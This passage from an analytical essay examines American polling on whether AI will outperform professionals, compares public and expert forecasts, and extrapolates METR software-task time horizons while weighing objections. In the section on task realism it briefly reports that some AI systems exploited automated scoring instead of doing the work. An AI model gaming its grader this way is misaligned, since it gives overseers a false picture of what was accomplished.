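| Creating software | 44% | 37% | 34% |
| Predicting stock-market trends | 40% | 32% | 26% |
| Personalized content recommendations | 38% | 35% | 31% |
| Scientific research | 33% | 28% | 26% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 31% | 31% | 22% |
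| Creating visual art | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Customer service | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Performing surgery | 23% | 21% | 14% |
| Driving cars | 22% | 22% | 14% |
| Writing news articles | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| Writing legislation | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| Composing music | 17% | 17% | 14% |
| Choosing job candidates | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| Writing TV scripts | 16% | 19% | 14% |
| Writing novels | 15% | 17% | 13% |
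| Running a business | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Judging court cases | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Complex ethical decisions | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Expectations fell mainly for technical work. The share who thought AI would translate better than professionals dropped by 12 points, and the share who thought it would write software better than professionals dropped by 7. Expectations for music, comedy and ethical decisions hardly changed. The target date also moved from 2034 to 2036, which should have slightly raised expectations among people whose view of AI's progress had not changed.

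For translation, most of the 12-point shift was toward expecting AI to be worse than professional translators. That share rose from 11% to 20%, while the share who were unsure rose from 12% to 16%.

In the 2026 poll, the share of people who said AI is better than professionals now was close to the share who expected it to be better in ten years: 47% and 45% for translation, 34% and 37% for software, and 26% and 28% for research. Across all 22 tasks, the second share was only 4 points higher on average. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that Americans as a group expect AI to improve very little by 2036, although 54% of the same sample thought it already was, or eventually would be, more intelligent than people.

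### Sampling error and question order

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for each poll as a whole. The margin for a single task in 2026 is wider, because each person rated a random 15 of the 22 tasks and only 711 people rated translation. That makes it about 4.7 points. The margin on the change between the polls combines the two:

$$\sqrt{3.8^2 + 4.7^2} \approx 6.0$$

The 12-point fall for translation is twice this margin. The falls for stock-market trends (8 points), software (7) and weather (7) are only just larger than their margins of a little under 6 points. The 5-point fall for scientific research could be due to chance. Among 22 tasks, about one change should also exceed its margin by chance alone.

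The order of the questions might explain the fall for translation, though chance does not. The 2026 poll asked about the present first and then the next decade. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,122 people in August 2025, asked about ten of the tasks in the opposite order. The table compares five of those tasks.

| Task | Now (2025) | In ten years (2025) | Now (2026) | In ten years (2026) |
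|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 34% | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 32% | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 23% | 14% | 22% |

The ten-year forecasts were much the same in three consecutive polls, in June 2023, 2024 and August 2025. In the first, YouGov found that 55% expected AI to be better at translation and 43% at software. The fall appeared only in the poll known to have asked about the present first, so question order is the more likely cause. The random choice of tasks is less likely, because the 2023 poll also gave each person a random 15 tasks from a list of 30.

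Question order could affect the results, because people who have just rated 15 tasks for today may repeat their answers when asked about the same tasks in the future, either to save effort or to seem consistent. The reverse order can distort answers too, since people who imagine AI in 2035 first may give the present lower ratings to show a difference. Opinion itself may also have changed in the nearly eight months between the two polls.

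The near-zero expected change for translation and software is therefore not reliable evidence of public opinion. In August 2025, the gap between ratings for now and for ten years ahead was 15 points for both tasks. Across the ten tasks that people rated both ways, the average gap was about 10 points in 2025 and 4 in 2026, and the true figure may lie somewhere between. People do not hold this expectation very firmly, since it shrank by more than half when the pollster swapped two questions.

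Some differences are larger than the margin of error. In 2026, the share who rated AI better was higher for ten years ahead than for now by 9 points for medical diagnosis, 8 for driving, and 7 for both surgery and weather. These differences are more precise than changes between polls because the same people answered both questions. Even if a quarter of them had moved into or out of the "better" group, the margin would be only about 4.5 points. The 2026 poll also asked the questions in the order that seems to shrink such gaps.

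The ranking of the tasks is also stable. Translation came first in all four polls, while therapy and ethical decisions stayed near the bottom. Therapy, judging and writing novels all ranked low, and these are much the same jobs that Dreksler and colleagues' public sample thought required subjective experience. YouGov did not ask for reasons, so any link between the two results is a guess. People have also long used computers for work like weather forecasting and translation.

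### Dislike, unfamiliarity and the standard of comparison

Some people may rate AI low because they dislike or distrust it, and some of the 2026 answers look like this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected AI to be "much worse" than professionals in ten years rose for 19 of the 22 tasks. For visual art it rose from 15% to 24%, and most of that rise came by August 2025, before the question order changed. In 2026, 10% said AI was much worse than professional translators now, but 13% said it would be much worse in ten years. At least a few people therefore expected AI to fall further behind translators, were expressing disapproval, or answered without much thought.

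But dislike would presumably lower ratings of present AI as well, and those rose by an average of 2 points between August 2025 and spring 2026 on the ten tasks in both polls. Gallup also found fewer people saying that AI does worse than humans, even as more people called it harmful. YouGov's respondents did not turn sharply against AI either. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative was 44% in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. The share who answered "very negative" rose from 19% to 24%, so a small group of respondents who had grown more hostile could have pulled some ratings down, but hardly by 12 points.

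Young adults may be a partial exception. The share of people under 30 who expected AI to translate better than professionals fell from 48% to 33%, while the share among those aged 65 and over fell from 58% to 51%. This fits Gallup's finding that hostility grew fastest among the young. However, fewer than 200 people under 30 rated translation in 2026, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

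Many people were also rating AI translation without having tried it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from the same week, only 26% had used AI to translate text. Respondents may also picture a professional in 2036 as a translator who works with AI. If so, they can expect AI to improve a great deal and still doubt that AI alone will do better.

Americans seem to think AI is still improving. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), most said it was advancing too quickly. People who see AI appear in their search engines and office programs may well feel that it is moving fast without concluding that it will outperform a surgeon.

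### Ratings beside measured performance

For three of the tasks, evidence about what machines can do already appears in earlier sections.

On scientific research, 26% of respondents in spring 2026 thought AI was better than professionals and 39% thought it was worse. Within eight months, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and, with one mathematician guiding it, proved the Riemann hypothesis, neither of which any professional had managed. Mathematics is unusual among research fields, though, because a computer can check a proof without anyone running an experiment. A respondent thinking of laboratory biology could have been right to answer "worse", and the proofs don't refute the 33% who expected AI to still be worse at research in 2036. But they make it harder to argue that AI will improve as little by then as the poll's totals imply.

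On software, 34% thought AI was better than professionals, 24% thought it was worse and 23% were unsure. The Riemann proof is also a very large piece of working code, and no human team has written a formal proof of similar importance so quickly. But a proof has an exact specification, while most commercial programmers have to find out what a customer wants. The length of programming task that an AI system can complete is a more representative measure, and forecasters can extrapolate it.

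On visual art, 22% thought AI was better and 43% thought it was worse. In the blind test of pictures that Chen and colleagues analysed, even the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made favourites nearly as often as if they had picked at random. This suggests that many people who say "worse" would not notice the difference in an unlabelled picture. It doesn't show that AI is better than professional artists, and the blogger who posted the pictures may have selected unusually good ones.

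### How experts' answers compare

The best comparison of public and expert ratings is a 2024 survey by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, published as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented papers at AI conferences whether AI, as it was then, would do various jobs better than the people who do them for a living.

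The widest reported gap was for driving, where 51% of the experts and only 19% of the public said AI would do better. The groups nearly agreed on writing songs, at 16% and 14%. The public's figures ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnosis. Its figures for diagnosis and driving are close to YouGov's later ratings of present AI, which were 22% and 14% in 2026.

The experts have a stake in AI, since three-quarters of them expected it to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. McClain and colleagues' findings also apply only to the experts who replied. But if enthusiasm alone explained their ratings, they should have rated AI's songs higher than the public did by a similar margin. They probably knew more about driverless cars than most people, who had never ridden in one.

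People can fear that AI will take their jobs and still believe that machines cannot be smarter than people, because an employer may replace a worker with a machine that is worse but much cheaper. 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The public was also more likely than the experts to foresee losses for musicians, teachers and doctors. Truck drivers were the exception, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs.

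The public and the experts look more alike when a survey asks for probabilities and quantities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. In one round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,022 members of the public answered between August and September 2025.

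In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts and the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the public's answers were largely similar. About a year later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

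One event cannot show that 10% was too low, since things with a 10% chance do happen. Some respondents also gave low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which doesn't depend on AI's ability. But others gave reasons that the proof has since undermined. They wrote that the problems needed "truly out of the box thinking", and one specialist doubted that current AI could do this sort of creative mathematics. Another cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The more optimistic forecasters often relied on a January 2025 remark by the head of DeepMind, who thought his company was within a year and a half of solving one, though the solution came from a different company 20 months after his remark.

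Here the superiority objection, in a mild form, came from experts. The public was no further off than they were.

The two groups differed more about how widely people would use AI. LEAP's experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI in 2030, while the public expected 21%. The experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while the public expected 15% and the superforecasters 45%.

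Forecasts like these depend on regulators and habits as well as on what machines can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that its abilities grow faster than people put them to use. He expects driverless cars to spread slowly, however well they drive, because companies have to deal with each city's rules in turn. Someone who sees no driverless cars in their own town may therefore underestimate how well the cars drive.

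## Testing the objections against a forecast from task lengths

YouGov asked Americans whether AI would write software better than professionals in ten years. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes measurements that allow a more exact forecast. It estimates how long a software task AI systems can complete and how quickly that length is growing. Extending the growth to a future date takes one line of arithmetic and a few premises, so each objection can be tested by checking which premises it contradicts.

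### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of them show the range:

| Time a skilled person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out which of four files is a shell script |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
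| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings. A 50% success rate is a stricter standard than it sounds, because only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded in the two collections that contain the longer tasks.

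Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β is how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. It was 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

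METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task a system can complete, not how long it can work unattended. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

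### A forecast for month-long tasks

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its value at a future date t is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{(t - t_0)/d}$$

where H₀ is the horizon at a starting date t₀ and d is the doubling time.

Choosing H₀ has become difficult because by May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR on 20 November, gives new measurements. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the two figures a forecaster needs: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete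 tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

So let H₀ be 40 hours, t₀ November 2026 and d 3.6 months. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. Getting there from 40 hours takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{40}\right) \approx 2.06 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2.06 \times 3.6 \approx 7.4 \text{ months}$$

which gives July 2027. As a capability forecast, this says that by July 2027 an AI system will have about a 50% success rate on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person a month.

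The date depends on the choice of doubling time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for models released since 2023. After enlarging its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019. The table starts from 40 hours in each case and adds a work year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
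| 129 days | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 196.5 days | December 2027 | December 2029 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar projection and describes its dates as "an extrapolation if the fitted trend continues". The same caveat applies to this forecast.

The record so far suggests that such extrapolations have been too slow. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would become able to do month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Doubling o3's 110-minute horizon every 207 days gives a horizon of about 13 hours for November 2026. The faster rate they saw among 2024 models, a doubling every 143 days, gives about 31 hours. The reported figure is about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress.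 It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The forecast has three premises:

1. The horizon goes on doubling at something like the present rate.
2. METR's tasks represent real work.
3. The inputs behind the growth, such as data, computing power and electricity, hold out.

Predicting what will happen to programmers requires the premise about real work, but predicting METR's next measurements does not.

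### The soul objection and the linking premise

The claim that machines have no souls contradicts none of the three. To reject the forecast because of it, someone would need a further premise, such as that nothing without a soul can complete a software task that takes a skilled person a month.

When a machine completes a task, it refutes a premise of this kind only for that task. Anyone who said in 2019 that an hour's programming required a soul had been proved wrong by 2025, and anyone who said the same of a day's programming had been proved wrong by 2026. An objector can always move the premise to longer tasks, but must then explain why a soul would become necessary somewhere between 40 and 167 hours, since a month's project consists largely of shorter tasks. Keeping to a plan for weeks may be a separate ability, but that would be a reason about memory and planning rather than souls.

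A premise about the kind of work is more plausible than one about its length, and METR's November update gives it some support. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* describes a similar limit when it denies that AI can currently replicate moral discernment.

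The same results have another explanation. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. This works best when a computer can check immediately whether an attempt has succeeded. Nobody can judge a new research direction or a philosophical argument that quickly.

If judgement requires a soul, better training should never bring machines' judgement up to a person's level. But if machines lack judgement because they lack feedback, they should catch up, perhaps slowly, as developers find ways to score judgement.

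### The best forms of the superiority objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is not a single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Each mind is a different mixture of many abilities. A squirrel can remember the hiding places of thousands of acorns, which no person can do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than us.

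Kelly is right that many comparisons have no answer. If one mind is better at algebra and another at consoling people, which is smarter depends on how much weight each ability gets. But a machine that scored higher than people on every ability would be smarter under any weighting, no matter how many abilities were counted. The forecast from task lengths also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because it concerns only software.

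Present AI looks much like Kelly's picture. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" a general intelligence, often expert but in some areas well behind people. Within software, a single number describes a model's ability better. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

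Kelly also argued that every mind involves trade-offs, so none can be best at everything. This claim could be tested if someone named the abilities in which machines will stay behind people. It would still be an odd defence of human superiority, because the same trade-offs limit human minds, and several specialised machines could together cover what one machine could not.

An older argument, that nothing can make something greater than itself, is false as a claim about particular abilities. Deep Blue beat Kasparov and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, though the engineers who built them could not have. A defender can answer that the real makers are everyone whose knowledge went into the machine. But then the argument is only that a machine can't exceed humanity as a whole, which doesn't contradict the forecast, because the forecast is about tasks that one skilled person can finish in a month.

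A better version of the objection is that people cannot train a machine to do a task well if they cannot recognise when it is done well. This is consistent with machines' successes in mathematics and programming, where people can often check an answer that they could never have found. It also suggests that progress might stop where judging a piece of work is as hard as doing it.

The third argument starts from how chatbots learn. They are trained to predict human writing, so one might expect them to level off at about the ability of the people who wrote it. But no single person wrote it, and a system that has absorbed the work of chemists and lawyers can already combine more knowledge than any of them has. Combining sources can also cancel mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is then right

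$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90% of the time. Real experts share many of their errors, so the gain is usually smaller, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most people make.

Machines also learn from more than human examples. AlphaGo went beyond its human examples by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning plays the same role in programming and mathematics, where a system can learn things from the results of its attempts that no human example contained.

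What remains of the argument is the prediction that machines will level off near the ability of the best people where they have only human examples or human approval to learn from. This is the form of the superiority objection that is easiest to turn into an empirical claim. If it is right, scores on judgement tasks will rise towards the human level and then flatten, while scores on checkable tasks keep climbing. The November results can't test this yet, because the models are still below people on judgement. The prediction also doesn't contradict the worked forecast. As *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out, a computer could score all the tasks in METR's original set automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind.

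### Whether METR's tasks represent real work

People who deny that METR's tasks resemble real work are disputing a premise of the forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that those who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which most jobs lack.

"A month of work" also means a month for a newcomer, because METR timed people who were new to each project. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 167 hours would take someone who knows the project about 9 to 33 hours.

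Automatic scoring also overstates what the machines can do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard benchmark, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, because the system had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

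These faults lower the horizon, but they don't necessarily slow its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If the true horizon for real software work were ten times shorter than the measured one, closing the gap would take 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current rate. To push the forecast back by decades, a sceptic has to show that growth is slower on real work.

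In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) accept that horizons have grown exponentially but question whether each doubling represents an equal advance. Reanalysing 228 of METR's tasks, they found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may not rise steadily with length beyond the present tasks either, so the step from 40 hours to 167 might be unusually easy or unusually hard.

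Finding out will be expensive. Four timed attempts at one 167-hour task would cost about $100,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in a separate study.

The separate study is a reason not to read too much into horizons. In early 2025, while horizons were growing quickly, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much, partly because of who chose to take part.

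In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

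The models failed mostly because of poor judgement. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have helped much.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do in an office, but weaker evidence about the future. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, the top score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. An employer may also accept work below the standard of Epoch's employees if it costs far less, and two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

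### Reliability over long tasks

A 50% success rate is too low for some purposes, such as running payroll. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% is 80% reliable only on tasks of about 8 hours. Month-long tasks are about 4.4 doublings longer, so at the current rate models would reach 80% reliability on them in March 2028, about eight months after they reach 50%.

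Higher standards cost more. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every hour of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each further stretch of length h:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

With h at 40 hours, the chance of success is 80% for a task of about 13 hours but reaches 99% only for tasks of 35 minutes or less. METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. One possible reason is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without reasoning first, while the accuracy of one reasoning model, Qwen3, stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

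The reliability objection is correct about present systems, and it is a good reason to be wary of headlines that give only the 50% figure. But it again mostly pushes the forecast dates back. The 80% horizon has doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon, which has doubled every 207 days. METR expects horizons at even higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

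### Data, computing power and energy

No exponential growth in a physical system lasts forever, and AI progress depends on chips, power stations and buildings, which take years to build and cost more each time. Developers also need data, and the supply of good human writing is finite. A system can generate its own practice in mathematics or programming, but when it practices month-long tasks, each attempt is long and yields only one result.

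Trends in these inputs have broken before. A 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which Kwa and colleagues mention, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate it would have grown about 300-million-fold between 2018 and 2026, which no company could have paid for. Yet time horizons kept doubling as the growth in computing power slowed, presumably because researchers found better methods. A shortage of one input therefore doesn't stop progress, but it can slow it a great deal. If the horizon reached 167 hours in July 2027 and then doubled only once a year, year-long tasks would arrive in early 2031 instead of July 2028.

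Research effort is also an input, but the evidence on it points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, examined how much AI was speeding up AI development inside the company. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

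The factor of two is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence again concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time on recent models, so it probably already includes some of the speed-up, and a forecaster should not halve it in response to the finding. The finding matters more for whether the rate will change again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI building better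 AI faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on this kind of calculation. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into

$$\frac{3.6}{1 - 0.9} = 36 \text{ months}$$

and the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. That is less absurd than it sounds, because a system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition. But if each doubling instead took 10% more time than the last, the horizon would reach a month in July 2027 and a year in January 2029, and would keep growing after that, with each doubling slower than the last. The two assumptions give nearly the same date for month-long tasks, so a measurement next summer would hardly tell them apart.
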